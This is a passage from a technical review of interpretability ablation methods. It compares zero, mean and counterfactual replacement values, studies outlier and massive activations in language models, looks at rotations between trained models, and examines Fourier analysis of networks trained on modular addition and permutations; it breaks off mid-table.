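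Miller and colleagues also showed that the replacement value can change which circuit is correct. They used a transformer compiled with Tracr, so its algorithm was known. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the token positions. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, which makes the connection appear essential. Either result can be correct, depending on whether working out token positions counts as part of the task.

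### Does the choice matter in practice?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 repeated their main experiment with a second replacement value. Most report that their conclusion held, although some of these checks could have revealed more than others.

The highest agreement between zero and mean ablation comes from Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. In seven open models, they located the 1 per cent of residual coordinates that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena, ablated them and measured the drop in grammatical accuracy. In five of the models, the drops under the two methods correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small.

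The five high figures were almost guaranteed. As described, the mean was a single number, averaged over all coordinates in all layers, and in those five models its size was only about 0.0001 or less, so substituting it was practically the same as substituting zero. Mean ablation normally gives each coordinate its own average, so the figures do not show that zero and ordinary mean ablation agree. GPT2-XL had averages clearly different from zero, and the two methods diverged in that model.

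Replacing the removed values with the mean instead of zero changed the results much more for random coordinates than for the selected ones. Ablating the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.61 points with zero and 7.88 with the mean, while ablating random coordinates lowered it by 1.68 points with zero and 5.82 with the mean. The gap between selected and random coordinates therefore shrank from about 5.9 points to 2.1, which a reader would miss by looking only at the selected coordinates.

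Li and Subramani ran a stronger test by replacing each component's value with its average at each token position. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with one scoring method and 0.80 with the other. The main contrast between the two kinds of circuit also held up under mean ablation. With the first scoring method, the extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit rose from 0.7 points under zero ablation to 1.6 under mean ablation for heads and feed-forward blocks, and from 29.4 to 36.1 for neurons.

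Bair, Xu and colleagues also found little difference between zero and mean ablation in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They zeroed random groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to find the five that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ablating those five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell by 1.0 point either way. Because the heads were chosen by zero ablation, the comparison shows only that heads chosen this way also matter under mean ablation. A search using mean ablation might have found other heads.

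Effect sizes differed most in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether tasks from the same cognitive domain share neurons. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, ablated them and tested the model on other tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain in Qwen2.5-32B.

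| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three values, ablating the neurons did more damage within their own domain than outside it, so the claim that domains rely on partly separate neurons holds. However, the domain that suffers most changes with the value, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zero ablation. Counterfactual values did about three to eight times as much damage as means. Han and colleagues explain that each partner problem had the opposite answer, so its activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer instead of only removing information about the right one. In Li and Janson's experiment, where the partner sentences had unrelated names, counterfactual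 ablation was among the mildest methods. Readers can therefore infer little about severity from the label "counterfactual" unless the paper also describes the pairs.

In one study, whether two groups of heads appeared to differ depended on the replacement value. Park and colleagues compared heads that appeared only after a model was trained in reasoning with heads found only in the original model. In a pilot on competition maths problems, mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so it did not separate the groups. They argue that a fair average is hard to construct when prompts differ in length, meaning and how far the reasoning has progressed, and they used zero ablation for the main study. Their argument is reasonable, but choosing a method because it separates two groups makes the separation weaker evidence that the groups differ. They treat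 a large effect only as evidence of what happens when heads are removed completely.

### Scores that have a replacement value built in

A large model has too many neurons to ablate one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change in each component. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe the simplest such score. For a component with value h(b) on the original input b and h(s) on the counterfactual input s, it is

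score = (h(b) − h(s)) × (gradient of the output score with respect to h).

The first factor contains the replacement value. The score estimates the effect of swapping in the counterfactual value (an interchange intervention). Estimating the effect of zeroing would require replacing h(s) with 0, which could change the ranking. If components A and B from the first example have equal gradients, A will usually score higher than B for zeroing but lower for swapping. A ranking that predicts the effects of swaps well may therefore predict those of zeroing badly, even if the gradients are accurate. Han and colleagues selected their neurons using a score of this type, which is another reason to expect counterfactual ablation to affect them most.

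The correct circuit is known for the Tracr model. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on it, one of them based on gradients. All three used or approximated resampling, but the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation, and the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections, then graded all three against the connections that matter under resampling, and every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

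### What the axes have to do with it

Rotating the axes does not move the zero vector or the mean vector. The mean does not move because averaging the activations and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then averaging. A researcher who ablates neurons and one who ablates rotated directions remove different parts of the activation. But if both use zero or both use the mean, they take the replacement values from the same vector c, so any difference between their results comes from the axes.

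Centring the coordinates changes what zeroing does. Many methods subtract the average activation before they choose their axes, as principal component analysis normally does. Setting a centred coordinate to zero sets the original coordinate to its average, so zeroing a centred component is mean ablation. In the example with A and B, centring alone reduces A's error from 9.25 to 0.25, without any rotation. A study that zeroes raw neurons and then zeroes centred principal components has changed both P and c, and the change in c may account for the whole difference in results. Sparse autoencoders introduce another reference point, because zeroing all the features of a dictionary leaves its constant vector b and the error term in place.

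The axes also determine which components the choice between zero and mean affects. Let m be the average activation vector, and let a linear readout with weights w use the activation. For an axis u, the squared error under zero ablation exceeds the error under mean ablation by

(w·u)² × (u·m)².

Zero ablation and mean ablation of a direction u agree exactly if u is perpendicular to the average activation vector. If u points along that vector, they differ by as much as the average allows. Massive activations, the few residual coordinates with very large, nearly constant values, are an extreme case of this difference.

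The usual objection to zero ablation also depends on the basis. For a ReLU neuron, 0 is an ordinary value that means "inactive", but a direction that mixes several such neurons generally has no value with that meaning. So zero ablation is easier to defend for ReLU neurons than for rotated directions in the same layer.

With optimal ablation, different bases need not share a reference vector. The method finds the best constant for one component while the others keep their true values. If the readout is nonlinear, the constants found along different axes need not be coordinates of any single vector. Comparing bases then changes c along with P, which may be acceptable if the aim is to remove as much spoofing as possible from each measurement.

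Resampling also depends on the axes because they determine which coordinates are correlated. Taking each coordinate's replacement from a different input removes these correlations, while taking all the replacements from one other input preserves them. For example, two neurons might always be equal, both +1 or both −1, and a later layer might compute their difference, which is always 0. Resampling the neurons separately gives them opposite signs half the time, which makes the difference 2 or −2, so the average squared error is 2. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, one coordinate is proportional to the neurons' sum and the other is always 0. Resampling these coordinates separately always leaves the neurons equal, so the error is 0.

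Principal components avoid part of this problem because they are uncorrelated over the data used to compute them. Resampling them one by one preserves the activation's mean and all its variances and correlations. It can still break more complicated dependencies, such as when one component is large only if another is close to zero.

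## What does removing residual-stream coordinates measure?

Huang checked an existing program for ablating attention heads and found that it did not ablate heads. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, and each head produces 64 numbers per token, for a total of 768. The attention block's output, which is added to the residual stream, also has 768 entries. The program zeroed the first 64 entries of this output to remove the first head, the next 64 to remove the second, and so on. But the block's output matrix has already mixed the heads by that point, so no group of 64 entries belongs to a single head.

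*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the correct procedure. The output of an attention block with n heads is

a = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ,

where h is a head's list of numbers, W is that head's slice of the output matrix, and ξ is a switch that is normally 1. In GPT-2 small each slice has 64 rows and 768 columns, so every head can write to every entry. Setting ξ₃ to 0 removes everything the third head writes. Zeroing entries 129 to 192 of a removes what all 12 heads wrote there, and it leaves what the third head wrote to the other 704 entries.

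Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and an output matrix puts their sum in the first entry of the output and their difference in the second. The output is (4, 2). Removing the first head changes it to (1, −1), while zeroing the first entry changes it to (0, 2). If the residual stream were rotated in a way that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, removing the head would have the same effect as before, but zeroing the first entry would not. The effect of zeroing a single entry of an MLP output also depends on the rotation, and such entries are a poor basis for circuits too.

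Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task. The model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then predict the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much each procedure lowered the log probability of the correct word. The effects had a correlation of 0.057 across the two procedures, and the top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

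Noise in the correct measurements cannot explain this, because they gave nearly the same ranking on two separate halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). On the second half, ablating the five heads chosen from the first half lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But Huang could not establish that GPT-2's five heads are specific to copying, because their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by a margin that random heads often matched. Both procedures also used zero as the replacement value, and both models come from the same family.

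### A few coordinates that matter a great deal

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that zeroing some sets of seven residual coordinates does more damage than zeroing others. If the coordinates were as arbitrary as the architecture allows, zeroing any seven should do about as much damage as zeroing any other seven. They were looking for a way to store large models at 8-bit precision, and found that a few coordinates held values up to 20 times larger than the rest. Rounding errors in those coordinates ruined the model's predictions.

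They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its size reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6 per cent of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 such values, all in six coordinates. They then zeroed the outlier coordinates, at most seven in any model, and compared the damage with that from zeroing seven random coordinates.

| Measure | Outlier coordinates zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed |
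|---|---|---|
| Increase in perplexity | 600–1,000% | 0.1% |
| Largest attention weight | from about 40% to about 20% | down by 0.02–0.3% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 5 predicts as well as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens, so an increase of 600 to 1,000 per cent is severe.

The comparison shows that the trained models depend on these coordinates, but the control matches the number of coordinates removed, not the size of the change. Replacing a value of 20 with zero moves the activation much further than replacing a value of 1. Dettmers and colleagues also report that nearly all the outliers were either always positive or always negative. This puts each one's average value far from zero, so the experiment can't show whether the damage comes from losing a constant or from losing information.

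Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied what outlier coordinates do in the last layer of eight models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was extreme on at least half of 50,000 text fragments, which gave between 4 and 38 per model. Zeroing the outliers lowered next-token accuracy from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Zeroing equally many random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent. Without the outliers, most of the models predicted a wider range of tokens, and fewer of the most common ones. When the researchers kept only the outliers, Pythia-12b predicted little besides words such as "the" and "a". They conclude that the outliers raise the scores of frequent words, which is a sensible default when the context gives little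 guidance.

However, zeroing the outliers made almost no difference in two of the eight models. OPT-13b's accuracy fell only from 42.7 to 42.5 per cent, although its four outlier coordinates were the most extreme in the study. Their contributions to the score of the word they favoured summed to almost zero. So a coordinate's size alone does not show how much it matters.

### Why the large values line up with the axes

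A network could store a large value along any direction. If the direction were random in a stream of 1,280 coordinates, each coordinate would typically receive about 1/√1280 of the value, or 3 per cent. Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model of that width in 2023 and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded Dettmers's threshold of 6 somewhere in their test data.

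They used kurtosis to measure this without a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their average square (for entries centred on zero). It is 3 for a bell curve and much larger when a few entries dominate. For example, a vector of 1,280 entries with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of about 1,280. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the unusually large values were specific to the original axes.

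The researchers then tested the possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike did not remove the outliers. To test whether limited numerical precision was responsible, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One model used the same rotation for every block, and the other used a different one for each. Both learned as well as an ordinary model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. But in the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in, which are the coordinates of the stored weights. This made Adam's separate rescaling of each weight's update the main suspected cause. With a different rotation for each block, only slight traces of the outliers remained, which suggests that the layers build them up together.

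Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they had not trained a model without Adam. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with the other method, although that method needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

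Later work on larger models fits this account. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, concentrate their activations in far fewer coordinates than models trained with Muon, a newer algorithm that updates each weight matrix as a whole. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less once pretraining has set a model's axes. When *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam with Muon for fine-tuning, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were nearly tied.

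*S2D* (2026) concludes from the earlier evidence that the extreme sizes are mostly by-products of optimisation, and that models do not need them. This is compatible with the damage that Dettmers and colleagues measured, because ablation shows only what a trained network relies on. To learn whether another network could do the task without it, researchers have to train one.

### Massive activations: zero against mean

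In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a still more extreme case, in which the large values occur only at particular tokens. They defined a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. For a short sentence, one layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Massive activations differ from Dettmers's outliers, which are large at many tokens. When Sun and colleagues applied his definition to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier coordinates, none of which held a massive activation.

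They replaced the massive values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Accuracy is the average over five sets of questions.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
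| LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. The model works just as well under mean ablation, which sets the original four values to the same numbers for every text, so it does not need any information they carry about the text. They act as constants, like b in y = wx + b. A researcher who had run only the zero ablation would probably conclude that the model needs information carried by these values.

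The two results differ so much because the largest massive activations vary little compared with their means. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0. By the earlier formulas for a linear readout, zeroing it should do about 330 times as much damage as substituting its mean. In LLaMA2-13B, where the largest averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, the ratio is about 7,700.

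Normalisation makes the problem worse, because one very large value shrinks all the others. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates holds 2,500 and the others each have a size of 0.5. Normalisation reduces the others to about 0.013. If the experimenter zeroes the large coordinate, they come out at about 1 instead, nearly 80 times larger. Zeroing one coordinate in the stream therefore changes the next block's input along every axis.

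Sun and colleagues found that once the massive activations appear, later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), a different group, explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these values are so much larger than the others at those tokens that normalisation produces nearly the same vector whatever the text. Attention heads can then use this vector as a fixed reference point.

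The same paper traces where the values come from in Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes them into the stream, and the 62nd cancels them by adding matching values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 blocks writes them, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. Zeroing the coordinates between these blocks may therefore do damage in two ways. It removes the values, and if a late block still writes its cancelling value, that value stays in the stream with nothing to offset it.

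### Does the result hold in other models?

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives some of its perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
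| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing the coordinates with their means did no harm in any of the selected models, which supports the interpretation that they act as constants. Zeroing them broke some models and barely affected others, even within the Gemma family, so the claim that the constants are indispensable is not well supported. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail.

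They computed one mean for massive activations at the first token and another for those at later tokens, because the two differ greatly in size. Substituting an average over all positions would have been practically the same as zeroing. If a coordinate is 2,500 at the first of 4,096 tokens and about 0 at the others, its average is about 0.6. Mean ablation would then have destroyed the model's performance as well, and the constants would have seemed to carry information.

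Researchers still disagree about whether networks need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and massive activations reappeared inside it. The paper takes this as evidence that they serve a function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that rearranging the normalisation steps suppresses them without harming performance. Both findings can hold if the network needs a fixed reference and massive activations are only one way to provide it. In the 2024 study, training with explicit constants built into the attention blocks also removed them.

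*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes outliers as scaling factors that adjust attention to the context. A fixed value at the first token can play this role because each later token can attend to it more or less strongly. Mean ablation shows that the stored value does not depend on the text. Because it leaves this mechanism intact, it does not measure how much the model uses the value on a given sentence.

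### Carrying a coordinate to another model

LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B both have massive activations in two coordinates, but the coordinates differ between the models (1415 and 2533 in 7B, 2100 and 4743 in 13B). *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines how the coordinates of separately trained models are related when the models have the same design. The study used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 residual-stream coordinates. The copies differed only in their random seed.

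For pairs of models, McCann recorded activations on the same text, subtracted the averages and computed the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. To test the rotation, McCann applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one model to another model's internal layers. It usually reconstructed the activations worse than a constant average would, but after the rotation it recovered between 85 and 99 per cent of their variance.

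The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity (no rotation), by a standard measure of distance between matrices, was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation is 32.00. Their eigenvalues, which describe the angles of rotation, also matched the random case. But a random reordering of the coordinates would score about the same on both tests, so McCann also measured the distance to the nearest reordering. It was 29.6, and would have been 0 if the models used the same coordinates in a different order.

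These figures are consistent with the evidence that Adam makes some coordinates special, because most coordinates can be arbitrary even if a few are not. The figures summarise all 512 axes, so a handful of outlier coordinates that correspond between models would hardly change them.

If two models' residual streams differ by a random rotation, on average only 1/512 of the squared length of one model's coordinate 5 lies along the other's, so zeroing coordinate 5 in both models is two unrelated experiments. The same problem affects any direction copied between the models without rotating it. When McCann added directions that steer one Pythia model's output to another Pythia model unchanged, they altered its output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. A large effect in the second model is therefore not evidence that the direction means the same thing there.

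Coordinates also drift during training. In a single run, the rotation that best aligned one layer at step 3,000 with the same layer at step 143,000 was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance between separate models.

Rotation does not explain all the differences between models. Even after rotation, the strengths of individual dictionary features correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 between Pythia models. McCann also trained a much smaller network to check brackets, aligned copies of it as well as possible, and used the ablation effects of ten components in one copy to predict those in another. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.52 to 0.69, so findings about whole components also carried over only partly, perhaps partly because the alignment was imperfect.

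Other 2026 studies find approximate rotations between models that differ much more. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* fitted a rotation between models that had each learned a single language. At the best layer, the rotation matched English to French correctly 98.1 per cent of the time. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared language models from five families, with up to about 13 billion parameters in the tests of transfer. It fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions that promote other words from one model to another. The rotated directions steered the second model 92 per cent as well as those from the best unrestricted linear map. Oskin chose a random basis before training and got models to adopt it without losing quality.

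To repeat a coordinate ablation in a second model, then, a researcher has to fit the rotation, apply it to the coordinate's direction and remove the resulting direction. The replacement value also matters. McCann's map subtracts the first model's average activation, rotates, and adds the second model's average, so mean ablation in one model corresponds to mean ablation in the other. Zero ablation generally has no such counterpart, because the map usually sends zero in the first model to a nonzero point in the second.

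## What do Fourier components show that neurons do not?

Separately trained copies of a model store the same information along different residual coordinates. Fourier components come from the task rather than the weights, so researchers can use them to describe every network that does the same arithmetic. The clearest case is modular addition, which takes the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number.

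### Waves over the inputs

In a network that adds a and b modulo 113, any quantity that depends only on a, such as one neuron's activation with b held fixed, has 113 values, one for each value of a. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a sum of 113 waves: a constant and, for each frequency k from 1 to 56, the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The waves with k = 14 complete 14 cycles as a runs through its values. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the transform as a basis change much like any other, because the waves are perpendicular to one another. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, multiplying each wave in a by each wave in b gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 components.

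The Fourier axes belong to a different space from the axes in earlier sections. Suppose H is a table of activations with one row for each of the 12,769 input pairs and one column for each neuron. Rotating the activation space replaces H with HR, which mixes the columns, and an experimenter can do this to a single run. The Fourier transform replaces H with FH, which mixes the rows and leaves the neurons separate. To remove a frequency from a neuron, the experimenter has to record the neuron's activation on every input pair, transform the results, set the components at that frequency to zero and transform back. Every wave except the constant averages to zero over all the inputs, so removing a frequency this way is mean ablation over the full set of inputs.

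A direction u in activation space corresponds to a Fourier component when the activation along u follows a single wave, for example u·h(a, b) ≈ cos(w(a + b)). Ordinary directional ablation can then remove the wave in a single run by removing u.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the input pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

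The finished network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and feed-forward blocks multiply these together to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) by the matching formula.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
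4. The logit for c adds up these cosines over several frequencies.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's. The network used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of their cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

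### Removing the key frequencies, or everything else

Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. They also removed larger parts of the computation:

| Part removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All of the logits' Fourier components outside the key frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
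| Everything in the neurons except key-frequency waves in a + b | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All of the MLP activations outside ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent. This is a tiny absolute improvement because the intact network's loss was already close to zero, but it suggests that the other frequencies contribute only noise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an explanation for similar two-layer networks, in which weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, gradually prunes the frequencies that the network does not use.

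Four more networks with different random seeds gave similar results. Each had three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

An experimenter can repeat the same two ablations throughout training to track how the network changes. To measure how well the network does without the rotation algorithm, the experimenter removes the key frequencies from the logits and computes the loss on the training pairs, called the excluded loss. The restricted loss is the loss when only the constant and the key-frequency waves in a + b remain, so it measures how well the algorithm does alone.

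In the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore replacing memorised answers with the rotation algorithm well before its test results improved. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. A researcher watching only the ordinary losses would have seen a sudden change at the end. The method is limited for prediction because the key frequencies come from the finished network.

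### One frequency in five neurons

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to work through by hand. Let the network have five neurons, numbered j = 0 to 4, and a single frequency of 72 degrees per step. To keep the arithmetic exact, the neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU:

h(j) = [cos(72°a + 36°j) + cos(72°b + 36°j)]²

Neuron j adds h(j) × cos(72°(c + j)) to the score of answer c. For 1 + 2, the correct answer gets its score as follows:

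| Neuron | Activation | Weight towards answer 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.81 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.81 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | 3.27 |

Answers 2 and 4 score 1.01, and answers 0 and 1 score −2.65. In general the five contributions add up to

5 cos²(36°(a − b)) × cos(72°(a + b − c)),

which is always largest at the correct answer. No single neuron computes this wave. Each responds at a different phase, and the terms that would favour wrong answers cancel in the sum.

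Zeroing any one neuron leaves all 25 sums correct. For 1 + 2, zeroing neuron 2 reduces the correct answer's score from 3.27 to 0.65, but the next-best answers' scores fall to 0.20. The five neurons also have the same average effect by symmetry, so ranking them by effect is uninformative. Mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average of 1 over the 25 pairs, leaves only 17 sums correct. When a and b differ by 2 or 3, all five true activations are below 0.4, so a constant 1 outweighs them.

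In the Fourier basis, the five output scores depend on only two of the five directions in activation space, one with entries cos(72°j) and one with entries sin(72°j). The scores don't change when the three perpendicular directions are removed, but removing both of these makes all five scores equal, so the network performs at chance.

Networks with ReLU behave similarly. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) give the formula for ReLU neurons with phases spread evenly around the circle. It contains the absolute value of cos(w(a − b)/2) instead of the square. This factor, absent from the exact trigonometric identity, weakens a frequency for some pairs (a, b), which is another reason to use several frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting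 weights can lead it to a qualitatively different algorithm for modular addition. Fourier ablations may not reveal the difference, because removing a frequency disables any algorithm that depends on it.

In Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a single frequency, and for 44 of them it was frequency 14. Removing one of those 44 would probably weaken that frequency by a few per cent. Someone ablating the neurons one by one would therefore probably find hundreds of small effects and no sign that the network uses five frequencies.

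Ablating neurons in groups would work better, since most neurons are associated with a single frequency, but the experimenter would first have to know which neurons belong together. Even then, ablating a neuron would remove its useful part along with the rest. Each neuron carries waves in a alone and in b alone as well as waves in a + b, and keeping only the a + b waves reduced the loss by 77 per cent.

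### Two readings of the same neurons

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining them. Another group is the 120 reorderings of five items, combined by doing one after another. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, to combine these reorderings, and disagreed about the algorithm it learned.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the Fourier account in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A representation assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), and multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. In modular addition, each Fourier frequency w is one irreducible representation. Its matrix for a rotates the plane by the angle wa, and the entries are cosines and sines of that angle (with signs). Reorderings have their own set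 of irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer.

The main network used two representations, one of 1 × 1 matrices and one of 4 × 4 matrices. In the neurons devoted to the 4 × 4 representation, ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77 per cent of the variance and ρ(ab) for only 11 per cent. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not change the loss, but removing those for ρ(ab) raised it from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who kept only the largest sources of variance could therefore have discarded the directions that affected the loss.

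Keeping only the predicted parts did not always lower the loss. Chughtai and colleagues measured this restricted loss for seven groups, averaging over four networks for each group. For reorderings of five items, the restriction lowered the loss from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. For transformers adding modulo 118, it raised the loss from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26. Perhaps the cut-off for key representations excluded some weak ones that these transformers used.

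Stander and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs without a Fourier transform and saw a different pattern. Each neuron took only a few distinct values, which were constant on cosets. One coset, for example, is the set of all 24 reorderings that send item 1 to place 5. In one idealised neuron, the first input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on its coset, and so does the second. The two contributions cancel exactly when the combined reordering sends item 1 to place 5. An active neuron therefore rules out that whole coset, and enough neurons of this kind leave only one answer. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 98 or 99 per cent in the other two.

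They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except for the 1 × 1 representation, where this is ordinary multiplication. They also altered the networks to test the coset account. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, a result that seemed especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication.

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has only trivial subgroups, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

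| Change to the network | Reordering five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
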